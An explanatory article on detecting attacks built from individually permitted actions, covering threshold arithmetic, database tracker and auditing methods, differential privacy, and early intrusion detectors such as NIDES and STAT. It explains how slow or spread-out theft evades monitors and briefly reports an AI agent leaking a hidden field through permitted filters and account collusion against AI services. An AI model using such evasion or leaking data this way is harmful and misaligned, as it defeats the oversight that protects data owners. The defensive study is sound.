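# Detecting attacks made of individually harmless actions: cross-event correlation in security monitoring

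## How permitted actions can add up to an attack

Intrusion detection means watching events in a computer system or network for signs that someone is breaking its security rules. Most intrusion detection software checks one action at a time. It alerts security staff when a login, opened file or network connection matches a known bad pattern or departs from a profile of normal use. Cross-event correlation means checking several actions together. Security staff need it because an attacker can often cause harm through steps that the rules allow individually. For example, an employee who is allowed to read customer records and send email has permission for every step of emailing those records to a competitor.

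Signature-based detection, the most common method at the time of Scarfone and Mell's 2007 handbook, matches each network packet or log entry against known patterns and keeps no memory of earlier requests. It therefore misses an attack made up of several events if no single event is a clear sign of one. Scarfone and Mell described this gap in the handbook, *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, which they wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

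### The basic terms

An event is one recorded action, such as a login or a file read. An alert is a detector's report that something needs attention, such as ten wrong password attempts on the payroll account. Navarro, Deruyver and Parrend (2018), in *A Systematic Survey on Multi-step Attack Detection*, count every alert as an event too, since a security system generates it, though many events are not alerts. Event correlation analyzes raw events together, including those that raised no alert. Alert correlation groups or links alerts that detectors have already raised, so it cannot find an attacker who never triggers one.

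A threshold is the score or count above which a detector raises an alert. Scarfone and Mell give the example of a maximum number of failed connection attempts in 60 seconds. The 60 seconds are the window, which is the period (or, in other rules, the number of consecutive events) that the detector evaluates together. The entity is whatever the detector counts failures for, such as a user, a host or an account. The detector's state is the information it stores about earlier events, which in this example is the running count.

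A rule that counts events in separate time windows can miss a burst that spans two of them. An example in Google Cloud's *Single and multiple event rules in YARA-L* counts logins in five-minute windows that do not overlap, with one result per user per window. Suppose a similar rule raises an alert at ten failed logins. Six failures at 9:04 and six more at 9:06 fall into different windows, so neither window reaches ten. Overlapping windows can count all twelve together, but they require more state and computation.

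Detectors make two kinds of error. A false positive is an alert about harmless activity. Scarfone and Mell give the example of a maintenance job that moves large files once a month. If it did not run while the detector was learning what is normal, it looks like a serious deviation when it does run. A false negative is malicious activity that raises no alert, such as a theft too small to cross the threshold. Scarfone and Mell note that reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that a detector flags, so it means little without knowing what the items are. The same detector can flag about 0.1% of harmless days and 4% of harmless months, as a later example shows.

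### Four ways in which harmless events compose

Individually harmless events can cause harm together through their volume, their order, the flow of data between them, or their spread across several accounts. The detector must store different information for each of these.

The simplest case is a series of harmless actions that add up to a harmful amount. One 5 MB upload is unremarkable, but four hundred of them may contain the customer database. To detect this, a monitoring system must keep a total for each entity over a time window, which requires storing little data. Docs.rs' *rsigma-eval 0.9.0*, the documentation of an open-source correlation engine, explains that the engine stores the time of each event for a rule that counts events, and the time and a number for a rule that sums a quantity. Rules that look for variety need the values themselves. Graylog's *Sigma Rules* gives the example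 of one account that logs in from five countries within ten minutes, which a count of logins alone would not reveal.

Actions that are harmless individually can be suspicious in a particular order. Graylog's example is a user who disables the antivirus software and then downloads an executable file. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) describes a detector for a rule of this kind, which forbids a program to send any message after it has read a file. The detector needs only one bit of memory per program, because it has just two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". A read moves it from the first state to the second, and any later attempt to send breaks the rule.

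In a real network, storing the bit takes little memory, but keeping it long enough and for the right entity is harder. Navarro and colleagues report that hours, days or months can pass between the stages of an attack, and that attackers need not follow a fixed order. A detector that keeps the bit for only an hour will not connect a read on Monday with a send on Thursday. Grouping events by host will also miss the connection if the attacker reads on one machine and sends from another. Datadog's *Sequence* lets rule writers choose the time frame and the related entities (a user, host or IP address) across which the steps must occur.

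Schneider's rule also forbids far too much, since it stops a program that reads the canteen menu and then sends a meeting invitation. The owner of a secret cares about data flow, meaning whether the data sent derives from the data read. To track this, a detector has to remember where data went, including which program opened the secret file and which copies or archives that program then wrote. Some products only approximate this. Microsoft's *Create and manage insider risk management policies* describes software that looks for sequences such as downloading, renaming, sending out and deleting, and connects the steps by file name. The software also keeps events in a sequence that the customer's settings would otherwise exclude from scoring. For example, a customer might normally exclude image files, but an image file can be used to disguise something else.

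Schneider, relying on an earlier proof by McLean, argued that no monitor that watches a single run of a program can enforce an information-flow rule exactly. For example, a program might read a secret bit and then send the digit 0. It has leaked the secret if it would have sent 1 had the bit been different, but not if it always sends 0. Both cases produce the same record of events, and better bookkeeping would not distinguish them, because they differ only in what the program would have done with a different secret. A monitor can still prevent the leak by enforcing a stricter rule, such as no sending after reading, but it then also blocks some harmless runs.

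A detector that tracks sign-in failures by account or by address can miss an attack spread across many of both. In password spraying, an attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts. Microsoft's *Chinese threat actor Storm-0940 uses credentials from password spray attacks* (2024) reports campaigns in which, in about 80% of cases, the attackers made only one sign-in attempt per account per day. They had thousands of addresses to send the attempts from. *IoT Devices in Password-Spraying Botnet* (Schneier, 2024) quotes Microsoft's warning that looking for repeated failures from one address or against one account will not detect this. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) describes an earlier attack on Microsoft that used a similar approach. The attackers made a low number of attempts from a distributed set of home internet addresses and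 got into an old test account that had no second login factor. Huntress' *No (Bad) CAP* describes a July 2026 campaign in which attackers rotated through roughly 12,800 addresses and limited each to about 900 attempts, which would allow some 11.5 million attempts overall.

To detect an attack spread across accounts and addresses, a detector must count events across them. It also needs linkage, the ability to tell that events from different accounts or sessions belong to one actor. Navarro and colleagues list common grounds for linking two actions, including shared or neighbouring addresses, closeness in time, and one action preparing the conditions for another. The total activity can be large even when each account's share looks modest. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three rival AI laboratories of drawing over 16 million exchanges from its Claude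 models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to train their own models on the answers. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges.

### Twenty megabytes a day

Amount is the only one of the four that can be worked through entirely with simple arithmetic. Suppose an account normally sends 30 MB a day out of the company, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far a typical day is from the average) of 20 MB. A thief using the account sends an extra 20 MB a day in small transfers. The company's daily alert is set at 90 MB, three standard deviations above the average.

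If daily totals follow a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve, an honest account exceeds 90 MB on about one day in 740. The theft raises the average to 50 MB, which puts the threshold two standard deviations above it, so the alert fires on about one day in 44. Over 30 days, the chance of at least one alert is about 50%, against 4% for an honest account. This difference is less useful across a whole company, because among 10,000 honest accounts, roughly 400 will also have had an alert that month.

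Over 30 days, the expected total is 900 MB without theft and 1,500 MB with it, an excess of 600 MB. The natural variation also grows, but more slowly. If the days are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add, so the variance of the total is 30 × 400 = 12,000 and its standard deviation is about 110 MB. The excess is therefore about 5.5 standard deviations, compared with one on a single day.

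The reason is that honest variation goes both up and down and partly cancels, while the thief's changes all go in the same direction. If the thief adds d per day and the daily standard deviation is s, then after n days the excess is n × d and the standard deviation of the total is s × √n. Their ratio, (d/s) × √n, grows without limit as n grows, however small d is.

It grows slowly, though. A thief who takes half as much per day needs four times as many days to stand out equally. At 20 MB a day, the excess reaches three standard deviations after nine days, when the thief has taken 180 MB. At 2 MB a day, it takes 900 days, by which time the thief has taken 1.8 GB, ten times as much. No company is likely to compare an account with its habits of two and a half years ago.

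A simpler remedy is to keep the daily alert and lower its threshold. The table compares three daily thresholds with one alert on the 30-day total, whose threshold is again three standard deviations above the honest average.

| Alert rule | Honest periods flagged | Periods with theft flagged | False alerts in 30 days, 10,000 honest accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day above 90 MB | 0.13% of days | 2.3% of days | about 400 |
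| Day above 70 MB | 2.3% of days | 16% of days | about 6,800 |
| Day above 50 MB | 16% of days | 50% of days | about 48,000 |
| 30-day total above 1,229 MB | 0.13% of 30-day periods | 99.3% of 30-day periods | about 14 |

Days with and without theft overlap heavily because their averages are only one standard deviation apart, and moving the threshold does not change that. Over a month, an account with theft would exceed 50 MB on about 15 days and an honest one on about 5. This difference is easy to spot, but only for a detector that counts alerts over the month, which is again adding up the days. Lowering the threshold helps even less when an attack depends on the order of actions or on data flow. A file read that precedes a leak can look exactly like any other file read, so the only setting that catches it flags every read of that kind.

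The calculation that gave 5.5 standard deviations assumes that daily totals are normally distributed and independent. They cannot be exactly normal, because a bell curve with this average and spread would put 7% of days below zero. Real transfers tend to have many quiet days and a few huge ones, which makes the daily false-alert figures too optimistic, though the total over many days is closer to a bell curve. The independence assumption matters more, because people have busy weeks and a heavy day tends to follow a heavy day. If the correlation between neighbouring days is 0.5 and halves with each further day, the standard deviation of the 30-day total rises from 110 MB to about 185 MB and the excess shrinks to 3.2 standard deviations. If whole months are busy or quiet together, the excess shrinks to one standard deviation and summing gains nothing. The calculation also assumes that the total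 is checked only once, at the end of the month. Checking it every day creates more opportunities for a false alert, which is one of the problems that sequential tests address.

Even when all the assumptions hold, a high total shows that an account's behavior has changed, not that its owner is stealing data. A designer might spend a month sending drafts to a printing firm, adding 20 MB a day to her usual 30 MB. Her total would be 1,500 MB and her excess 5.5 standard deviations, the same as the thief's. Honest projects are surely far more common than thefts, so most of these alerts will concern people like her. No threshold on the total can separate the two accounts. Telling them apart takes other information, such as where the files went or whether her colleagues' totals also rose.

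Microsoft's insider-risk software partly does this. Besides scoring activity daily, it compares what a user has sent out over a period with the norm for users in the organization over the past 30 days. It can narrow the comparison to people with similar job titles, similar rank or access to the same document sites. Sensitive content raises the score. However, because this comparison measures users against their colleagues, someone who always sends a lot may look suspicious every month, while a light user could double her traffic without standing out.

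Comparing an account with its own past has the opposite weakness, because the past may include the theft. Scarfone and Mell warn that a profile which updates itself can absorb malicious activity that increases slowly enough. In the example, a detector that recalculates the average from the latest month will treat 50 MB a day as normal from the second month on. A profile that never changes avoids this but goes out of date as people's work changes.

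The thief can also keep the daily amount small and spread it across accounts, for example by taking the same 20 MB a day through ten such accounts, 2 MB from each. After 30 days, each account shows an excess of 60 MB, about half a standard deviation, which is too little to detect. Even if the detector could identify the ten accounts and add them together, their combined normal variation would be about 350 MB, so the full 600 MB excess would be only 1.7 standard deviations. Accounts that exist only for the attack have no legitimate traffic to mask the theft, so linking them can be enough to expose the whole operation.

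## How harmless database answers add up to a secret, 1979 to 2010

In the 1970s, database researchers worked on an unusually exact version of this problem, known as the inference problem. A statistical database answers questions about groups, such as the total salary of a department, but not about individuals. This lets a hospital or census office share useful figures without giving access to anyone's record. Each question is an event, and each answer is harmless by itself. But as Denning and Schlorer explained in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, the statistics contain small traces of the data behind them, and someone who correlates enough of them can work out an individual's value.

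In *Data Security*, Denning and Denning called safeguards against such sequences of questions inference controls. They distinguished these from access controls, which decide who may read what, and flow controls, which restrict where data may travel. Neither of the other two was enough. Even access controls that tracked where a piece of data came from kept no record of the information already given out, as Dobkin, Jones and Lipton pointed out in *Secure Databases* (1979), so they treated a user's hundredth question like the first.

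### Dodd's salary

The obvious safeguard is to refuse questions about groups below a minimum size. Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker* (1979), tested it on an invented college with 12 employees. The college's database answers only questions about groups of 2 to 10 people. The upper limit is necessary because anyone who knows the total for all 12 employees and the total for 11 of them can subtract to find the remaining person's value.

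Suppose a colleague knows that Dodd is the only woman among the computer science professors. He asks the database for the total salary of the college's five women and gets $90,000. He then asks for the total for the four women who are not computer science professors and gets $75,000. The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary. Both groups are well within the limits on group size, so a check that examines each question separately approves both.

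The group of four is a tracker, a group that lets a user calculate an answer the database would refuse to give. To use this kind of tracker, the user must know something about the target and find a new tracker for each person. Denning and colleagues found a general tracker that works for any target. If the database has n records and answers no question about fewer than m of them, any group with between 2m and n − 2m members can serve as a general tracker. At the college that means 4 to 8 people, so the seven men qualify.

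To get the total for a forbidden group, the user asks for the totals for "the forbidden group or a man" and "the forbidden group or a woman". Including the men or the women makes each group large enough for the query to be permitted. The user then adds the two answers and subtracts the total for the whole college. People outside the forbidden group are counted in one of the answers and its members are counted in both, so the subtraction leaves only the members' total. For Dodd, this gives $119,000 + $90,000 − $194,000 = $15,000.

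Raising the minimum group size, m, does not help much. General trackers can exist until m exceeds a quarter of the records, and a pair of groups used together can reveal the same information until m exceeds a third. With a minimum of four, the college's database answers only questions about 4 to 8 people, yet Denning and colleagues still derived Dodd's political contribution ($50) from four permitted sums. Stricter limits make the database nearly useless for statistics, and even then trackers for particular individuals usually exist.

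Trackers are also easy to find. A database with at least 4m records always has a general tracker if its people fall into at least 2m + 1 distinguishable classes. Schlörer found that ten characteristics were enough to tell apart 98% of the records in one medical database. This variety also makes a database worth consulting. Denning and colleagues concluded that an owner cannot keep complete secrecy while giving exact statistics about arbitrary groups.

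Interfaces that translate ordinary language into database queries have the same weakness. *SAFENLIDB* (2025) lists inference from several rounds of aggregate questions as one of the threats to these interfaces. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes an AI agent that disclosed facts about a hidden field through permitted filters and row counts, and calls this a modern instance of the tracker problem.

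### Refusing the question that completes the set

A database can also use query auditing, which checks each new question against everything the database has already answered. The auditor, a program between users and the data, refuses to answer if the new answer and the earlier ones would together determine a secret. Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, calls this online auditing and distinguishes it from offline auditing, which examines a finished series of answers and can only detect a breach after it has happened.

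For sums of salaries, the auditor's check is ordinary algebra. Each answer is a linear equation in the unknown salaries, and the auditor looks for a combination of equations that isolates one of them. It would answer the question about the five women and then refuse the one about the four. If the colleague had asked about the four first, it would have answered that question and refused the one about the five. An honest researcher who later needs the refused figure cannot get it either.

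Yes-or-no values are harder. In an example adapted from Shmatikov, four patients W, X, Y and Z may each have an illness, and a user learns three counts:

- Exactly one of W, X and Y has it.
- Exactly one of Y and Z has it.
- Exactly one of X and Z has it.

These equations would have many solutions if the unknowns were salaries, but they have only one because each person is either ill or healthy. X and Y must be alike, since each is the opposite of Z. They cannot both be ill, because the first count would then be at least two. So X and Y are healthy, and W and Z are ill. An auditor that used the salary method would have approved all three answers.

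An exact check on counts of this kind is coNP-complete, so every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Krokhin (2008) identified which classes of statistical query an auditor can check in polynomial time, and showed that all the others are coNP-complete if a plausible conjecture holds. Vaidya, in *An Efficient Online Auditing Approach to Limit Private Data Disclosure*, says that existing online methods need a lot of computing time and storage. The auditor can reduce the computation by refusing any query it cannot quickly show is safe to answer, but then it also refuses harmless ones.

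A refusal can also reveal the secret. In an example that Shmatikov credits to Nissim, a user asks for the sum of three numbers and gets 15. He then asks for the largest, and the auditor refuses. If the largest were 7, the auditor could have answered safely, because the user would not know which number it was. Answering is dangerous only if the largest is 5, because then all three must be 5. The user can work this out, so he learns all three numbers from the refusal.

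In 2005 Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed a remedy called simulatable auditing. The auditor decides whether to answer from the new question and the earlier questions and answers, without looking at the data needed to answer the new question. The user could run the same calculation, so he learns nothing new from a refusal. However, the auditor has to refuse more often. After the sum of 15, a simulatable auditor must always refuse to name the largest number, because the three numbers might be equal, even though they almost never are. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) describes another auditor designed to avoid leaks through refusals, for mixtures of sums, maxima, minima and deviations.

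### A wall that depends on what you have read

Auditing takes a lot of computation because the program has to work out what all the answers jointly imply. The Chinese Wall policy, which Brewer and Nash proposed in 1989, avoids this calculation. It deals with conflicts of interest, such as when a consultant advises one bank and could pass its plans to a rival. Young's *Foundations of Computer Security* gives the example of a lawyer for American Airlines, who should not also work for United Airlines but could work for McDonald's.

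The Chinese Wall policy sorts companies into conflict-of-interest classes, and a user may read the files of at most one company in each class. Sandhu's *The Chinese Wall Lattice* gives an example with two banks, A and B, and two oil companies, X and Y. A new consultant may open any of the four companies' files. Once she has read a file from bank A, the system denies her access to bank B, but she can still choose either oil company. Whether a request for bank B's file succeeds therefore depends on what she has already read. The system needs to store only one company per class for each user, far less than an auditor's full list of questions and answers.

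Restricting only what people read leaves a gap. Suppose one consultant has access to bank A and oil company X, and another has access to bank B and the same oil company. If the first copies bank A's figures into a file at X, the second can read about both banks without breaking the rule. Brewer and Nash therefore restricted writing as well. According to Kessler's *On the Chinese Wall Model* (1992), a user in the original model can get write access to only one object, and only early in the system's life. Kessler relaxed this limit by letting the conflict classes change as information moves, so that the system adds walls over time. Neither version prevents the two consultants from sharing information outside the system.

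### How wrong the answers have to be

If exact answers cannot be safe, the database owner can give slightly inaccurate ones. Denning and colleagues had already suggested altering the data or the answers in ways unknown to the user, or computing answers from random samples. In 2003 Dinur and Nissim showed how much error is needed to protect the data.

Their database holds one secret bit, a yes or a no, for each of n people. A user may ask how many people in any chosen group have a yes, and each answer may be wrong by up to E. If he has answers for every possible group, any list of bits he finds that fits them all to within E is wrong about at most 4E people. Consider the group of people whose true bit is no but who have a yes on the list. The group's true count is zero, and its count on the list is its size. The database's answer is within E of both, so the group has at most 2E members. The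 same argument limits the opposite mistakes to 2E. With 1,000 people and errors of up to 20, the user gets at least 92% of the bits right.

Nobody can ask about every group, since 1,000 people form 2^1000 of them. Dinur and Nissim's more practical result uses randomly chosen groups. Only somewhat more than n questions are enough to recover nearly all the bits in feasible computing time, provided the errors are well below √n, or about 32 for 1,000 people. *AuditLock* (2026), a paper on checking releases of synthetic data, gives figures for a reconstruction of this type with 400 rows. Mean recovery was 64% after 40 questions and 84% after 200. Half of the runs recovered everything with 360 questions, and all of them did with 400.

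*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* quotes a lesson from Dwork and Roth's textbook: "Giving overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy." It also says that Dinur and Nissim's discovery led directly to the definition of differential privacy.

### Adding up the losses

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can influence what the database releases. Dwork, in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, places it where older safeguards stop, in a setting where privacy remains difficult even if the owner fully controls access, flow and purpose. The definition compares two databases, D and D′, that differ in one person's record. A randomized program M satisfies it if, for every set S of possible outputs,

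Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ

Here ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure, which is zero in the simplest version. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so Dodd's record can make any output at most about 10.5% more likely. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that she was in the database could become at most 52.5% sure.

For a count, the program can achieve this by adding random noise whose average size is 1/ε. If ε is 0.1, the answer is off by 10 on average. But if a user asks the same question 100 times and gets fresh noise each time, the average of the answers will typically be off by only about 1. The noise partly cancels, as normal variation did in the example of the thief's 20 MB a day.

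Under the basic composition rule, if each of k answers has a loss of ε, the total loss is at most kε, even when the user picks each question after seeing the previous answers. For k = 100 and ε = 0.1, that limit is 10. Since e^10 is about 22,000, the even bet could become 99.995% certainty.

In 2010 Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan proved a better bound for long series. If the owner accepts an extra failure allowance δ′, the total loss is at most

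ε × √(2k × ln(1/δ′)) + kε × (e^ε − 1)

When ε is small, the first term dominates, and the total grows roughly with √k. Here too, the answers partly cancel out, because some happen to be evidence for the truth about a person and others evidence against it. The table uses a δ′ of one in a million.

| Loss per answer (ε) | Answers (k) | Total if losses add | Total under the 2010 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
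| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 | 6.3 |

For ten answers the plain sum is the tighter limit, and an owner may use whichever is smaller.

These rules let a database owner set a leakage budget, a cap on the total information that a series of answers may disclose. Suppose the owner sets a total of 1 and expects to answer 100 counting questions. If losses add, each answer may use 0.01 of the budget and needs noise that averages 100. Under the 2010 bound, each may use about 0.018, and the noise falls to about 54. An error of 54 hardly matters in a count of a million taxpayers, but it makes a count of 12 employees useless. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering. If it fixes each question's share of the budget in advance, that refusal reveals nothing about the data.

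Researchers are still extending this accounting. Under a different definition of privacy, called statistical privacy, earlier composition results required the database to change substantially between questions. *Parallel Composition for Statistical Privacy* (2026) removes that requirement.

### Where the assumptions fail in security logs

A query auditor has to be told which data is secret. At the college that is easy, because only the salary column is secret. In a company's file logs, the secret may be a merger plan in one of several million documents, and the security team may not know which. The Chinese Wall needs less information, only a label saying which company each file concerns, but somebody still has to apply the labels. Differential privacy doesn't need a list of secrets, but it protects individual records, and its guarantee weakens as a secret spreads over more of them. For example,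 a noisy total can hide Dodd's salary but still reveal the size of the payroll.

The auditor also needs a complete history, because it can consider only the answers it has on record. Security logs are rarely complete, because companies delete old entries, some machines send no logs, and an employee can photograph a screen. Differential privacy tolerates outside knowledge better than auditing does, but its privacy budget still has to include every release from the same data.

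A more basic obstacle to using noise in security monitoring is that employees need exact data. A database can overcount taxpayers by 54 and still be useful, but an employee who opens a contract needs the actual contract. Most events in a security log record exact disclosures like this. A monitor can cap how many files an account opens, but no theorem guarantees that the cap will prevent a leak, because one file may contain everything the thief wants.

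If the auditor keeps a separate history for each user, two colleagues can each ask one of the Dodd questions and subtract one answer from the other. A single history for all users prevents this, but then one person's questions limit what everyone else may ask. Burnat (2026), in *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion*, examines the same choice in services that retrieve a customer's documents for a language model. Such services often give each account its own differential-privacy guarantee. Burnat shows that when accounts pool their results, their combined privacy loss grows with the square root of the number of accounts, so 100 accounts incur roughly ten times the loss promised for one. The paper's audit covers groups up to a size that the service declares in advance. It does not solve the problem of estimating how many accounts are working together when they try to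 hide it. AI services whose users can open many unlinked accounts face the same problem.

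## User profiles, state machines and windows over system calls, 1980 to 2002

Operators of shared computers in the 1970s charged for computer time, so they kept records of who had used the machine, when and for how long. The operators seldom had the information that a query auditor needs, but James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980) explained how a security officer could search these accounting records for misuse.

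The consultancy wrote for a customer whose records were useful mainly for finding attempts to open forbidden files. It expected operating systems to take over blocking such attempts. The records would then be virtually the only way to detect use that was "authorized but excessive".

The firm distinguished three kinds of inside threat, in increasing order of how hard they are to detect. A masquerader uses someone else's account, so his activity adds to the owner's and should change the account's hours or volume of use. A legitimate user who misuses his own access may not change anything measurable. A clandestine user has enough control of the machine to keep his actions out of the records. The firm conceded that no statistical method would detect small misuse by a legitimate user, such as extracting two extra records or printing Snoopy calendars.

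Its prototype combined each user's records into sessions and grouped the sessions that used the same programs and files. It compared each session's connection time, input and output, and file references with fixed limits and with the averages of earlier sessions in the group. It reported any value more than 2.58 standard deviations from the average. (The firm put such values in the "five percent range", but on a bell curve they make up only 1%.)

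A session contains many events, so this was already a form of event correlation, but the prototype evaluated each session separately. It also calculated statistics for the day's sessions as a group but did not use them. The firm suggested comparing the day's average with the long-term average, which could expose a user who takes slightly too much in every session, just as a monthly total exposes a thief who takes 20 MB a day.

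### Denning's model

Denning, who had earlier helped discover the trackers that defeat limits on database queries, turned this approach into a general design in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). The design did not depend on a particular computer or type of attack. It rested on the hypothesis that security violations produce abnormal patterns in a system's audit records.

Each audit record has six fields: the subject (usually a user), the action, the object acted on, any error, the resources used and the time. One command can produce several records. In Denning's example, a user called Smith tries to copy a game into a system library where he has no permission to write. The first two records show that he ran the copy program and read the game file without error, and the third contains the error from his failed attempt to write.

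A profile describes how a subject normally behaves toward an object, using one of three metrics. An event counter counts the events in a period, such as logins per hour. An interval timer measures the time between two related events, such as successive logins to an account. A resource measure records how much of something is used, such as pages printed in a day. Denning listed five statistical models for deciding whether a new value is abnormal.

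| Model | A new observation is abnormal if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | it crosses a fixed limit | more than ten wrong passwords in a short time |
| Mean and standard deviation | it is too far from the past average | far more pages printed than usual |
| Multivariate | the combination of values is unusual | little processor time but heavy input and output |
| Markov process | this event rarely follows the previous one | a command the user never types after the last one |
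| Time series | the value is improbable at this time, given the order and spacing of earlier ones | a gradual rise in file reads |

The second model works with any distribution. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/d² of values lie more than d standard deviations from the average. For d = 4, that limit is 6.25%, whereas on a bell curve only about 0.006% of values lie that far out. Without assuming a distribution, an operator can therefore guarantee only a much looser limit on the rate of false alerts.

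The Markov model takes order into account, but only one step back. It uses a table of how often one type of event follows another. Suppose a clerk often lists her files after reading one, and often sends mail after listing files, but never sends mail directly after reading. The model would flag a read followed directly by mail, but not a read, a listing and then mail, because both steps in that sequence are common.

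The time-series model can detect gradual shifts that the average-based model misses, though Denning noted that it costs more to run.

### How SRI combined many small deviations

SRI International, the California research institute where Denning developed the model, built a series of detectors from it. *The NIDES Statistical Component* (Javitz and Valdes, 1994) explains the statistics of a late version, NIDES. The program compares a user's recent behavior with a long-term profile and calculates a new score after every audit record.

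NIDES does not cut the past into windows. It gives older activity less weight. In the long-term profile, activity loses half its weight every 30 days. For most short-term measures the half-life is about 100 relevant records, so the 200th most recent record counts a quarter as much as the latest. This avoids the problem of a burst that falls across the boundary between two windows, and it requires little memory. To measure bursts of activity, for example, NIDES keeps a single decaying count. When a new record arrives t minutes after the last one, and the half-life is h minutes, the update is

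new count = 1 + old count × 2^(−t/h)

If a count is 80 and its half-life is ten minutes, it decays to 40 after ten minutes, and a record that arrives then raises it to 41. NIDES runs this calculation with half-lives of 1, 10 and 60 minutes.

Other measures cover which commands, files and remote computers a person uses. NIDES converts each result into a score, S, based on how rarely that user's past activity was as unusual. A result in the most unusual 5% scores about 2, and one in the most unusual 0.3% scores about 3. The overall score, T², is the average of the squared S scores.

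Because T² averages the squared scores, many mildly unusual measures can raise it more than one extreme measure. With ten measures, if one scores 3 and the other nine score 0.5, T² is (9 + 2.25)/10, or about 1.1. This is close to the average for normal behavior, so the extreme measure can go unnoticed. If all ten score 1.5, T² is 2.25, twice as high, although each score is only mildly unusual, with 13% of normal results at least as extreme.

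T² ignores correlations between measures, even though something as harmless as a busy day may raise all ten scores at once. NIDES partly allows for this by setting its thresholds from past values of T² instead of assuming that the measures are independent. Javitz and Valdes still considered the limited use of combinations of measures one of the component's main weaknesses.

NIDES also includes a more specific improvement for detecting people who browse through files. An intruder may open many files that the account's owner seldom uses. If each file accounts for 2% of recent accesses, against almost nothing in the past, no single difference is statistically significant. NIDES therefore pools the least-used files, up to a total of about 1% of past accesses, into one "rare" category. If 30% of recent accesses fall into this category, the change is obvious. However, pooling makes it harder to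 detect someone who keeps returning to a single rare file.

The half-life also determines how long such browsing stays visible. If a user opens ten rare files in a row, the category's weighted share rises from 1% to about 7.6%, then falls to about 4.3% after another 100 normal file accesses. Browsing at a steady low rate produces no peak.

Two details of the evaluation make its error rates hard to interpret. Javitz and Valdes defined the false-positive rate as the share of harmless audit records that scored above the threshold. At a rate of 0.1%, a user who generates 1,000 records a day exceeds the threshold about once a day on average, although the flagged records come in clusters because successive scores overlap. To estimate detection, they scored one user's normal records against another user's profile, which imitates a stranger using the account but gives little evidence of how well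 the system would detect an employee who does his usual work and takes a bit extra.

NIDES also almost entirely ignores the order of events. Javitz and Valdes considered tracking every sequence of three events, but even 20 types of event allow 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 sequences. Most would be so rare in a user's normal behavior that seeing one would mean nothing. Javitz and Valdes left known attack sequences to a separate set of hand-written rules.

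### Weekly profiles at Los Alamos

NADIR, a detector at Los Alamos National Laboratory, also added up weak signs, but it used rules that the laboratory's security staff helped write. It covered a network with nearly 4,000 users (Hochberg, Jackson and colleagues, 1992, *NADIR*). It collected records from the computers that controlled logins, stored files and moved files into less protected parts of the network. Every week it summarized each user's activity in a profile of 147 fields, such as failed logins and night-time file accesses.

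Each user starts the week's analysis with a Level-of-Interest of zero, and every rule that matches adds points. One rule applies to users who have logged in often enough not to be beginners and whose share of failed logins is far above average. The auditors then receive a list of users ranked by total, with the rules each one triggered. Failed logins on one computer and file errors on another can thus move a user up the list even if neither is serious alone.

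A second set of rules treats the entire network as one entity. For example, NADIR checks the number of logins with nonexistent user numbers against separate hourly, daily and weekly limits. The hourly limit helps detect a burst of guesses, while the weekly limit helps detect a slow series. Because the rule counts guesses across the whole network, an attacker can't evade it by spreading them over many user numbers.

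The profiles reduced more than 30 MB of file-storage records a week to about a quarter of a megabyte by keeping counts and discarding most of the order of events. Someone who copied secret files and then moved files to an open area would have the same weekly profile as someone who did the same things in reverse order. An auditor could still consult the original records, but only after something else had aroused suspicion.

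Most of the people NADIR flagged were false positives, neither intruders nor deliberate misusers. Hochberg and colleagues accepted this because the list of flagged users was short enough to review and often led to useful corrections of users' mistakes. NADIR found failed attempts to use other people's user numbers, and users who had broken the rules by automating their logins. It also detected intrusions that security officers had staged. In more than two years, staff found no misuse within its scope that it had missed, but this is weak evidence because they had no independent way of finding misuse.

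### An attack as a path through states

In the early 1990s, researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, worked directly on the problem of order. In *STAT*, Porras proposed describing an attack as a series of changes that takes a computer from a safe state to a compromised one. Ilgun (1993) built the first prototype, USTAT, which read the audit records of Sun's Unix system.

A STAT diagram has conditions for each state and an action on each arrow. Suppose an attacker creates a program file, gets the system to mark it as running with the administrator's privileges, and then starts it. The first arrow is creating the file. The resulting state has two conditions, that the file exists and that its creator is not the administrator. The second arrow is marking the file, and the third is starting the program.

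In *State Transition Analysis*, Ilgun, Kemmerer and Porras (1995) represent an attack as a diagram of only the events that must occur for it to succeed. The attacker can list directories or read mail between these steps without affecting the match. The actions in the diagram are also more abstract than audit records, so one arrow can cover several commands that have the same effect. Eckmann, Vigna and Kemmerer (2002) explain that the designers hoped this abstraction would let one description cover new variants of an attack, which most signature-based detectors missed.

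The detector has to keep unfinished attacks in memory. USTAT stores them in a table where each row records a partial match, the state it has reached, and the files and users involved. When an event matches the next transition, USTAT adds a row for the new state. It keeps the old row too, because the same first step might lead to a second attack. If a condition stops being true, for example because someone deletes the file, USTAT discards the row.

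Unlike a NIDES profile, this kind of memory does not fade, however many events come between two steps. But the table fills up with ordinary first steps. If 1,000 people each create a program file, the example diagram adds 1,000 rows to the table, and almost none will be followed by a change of privileges. STATL, a later description language presented by Eckmann and colleagues, lets people writing descriptions choose whether a step keeps or removes the earlier partial match. Commercial monitoring products later offered similar pattern languages.

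Someone also has to diagram an attack before the system can detect it. Vigna, Eckmann and Kemmerer (2000) acknowledge in *The STAT Tool Suite* that detectors that look for described attacks produce few false positives but miss attacks nobody has described, while detectors that look for abnormal behavior can catch new attacks but produce more false positives.

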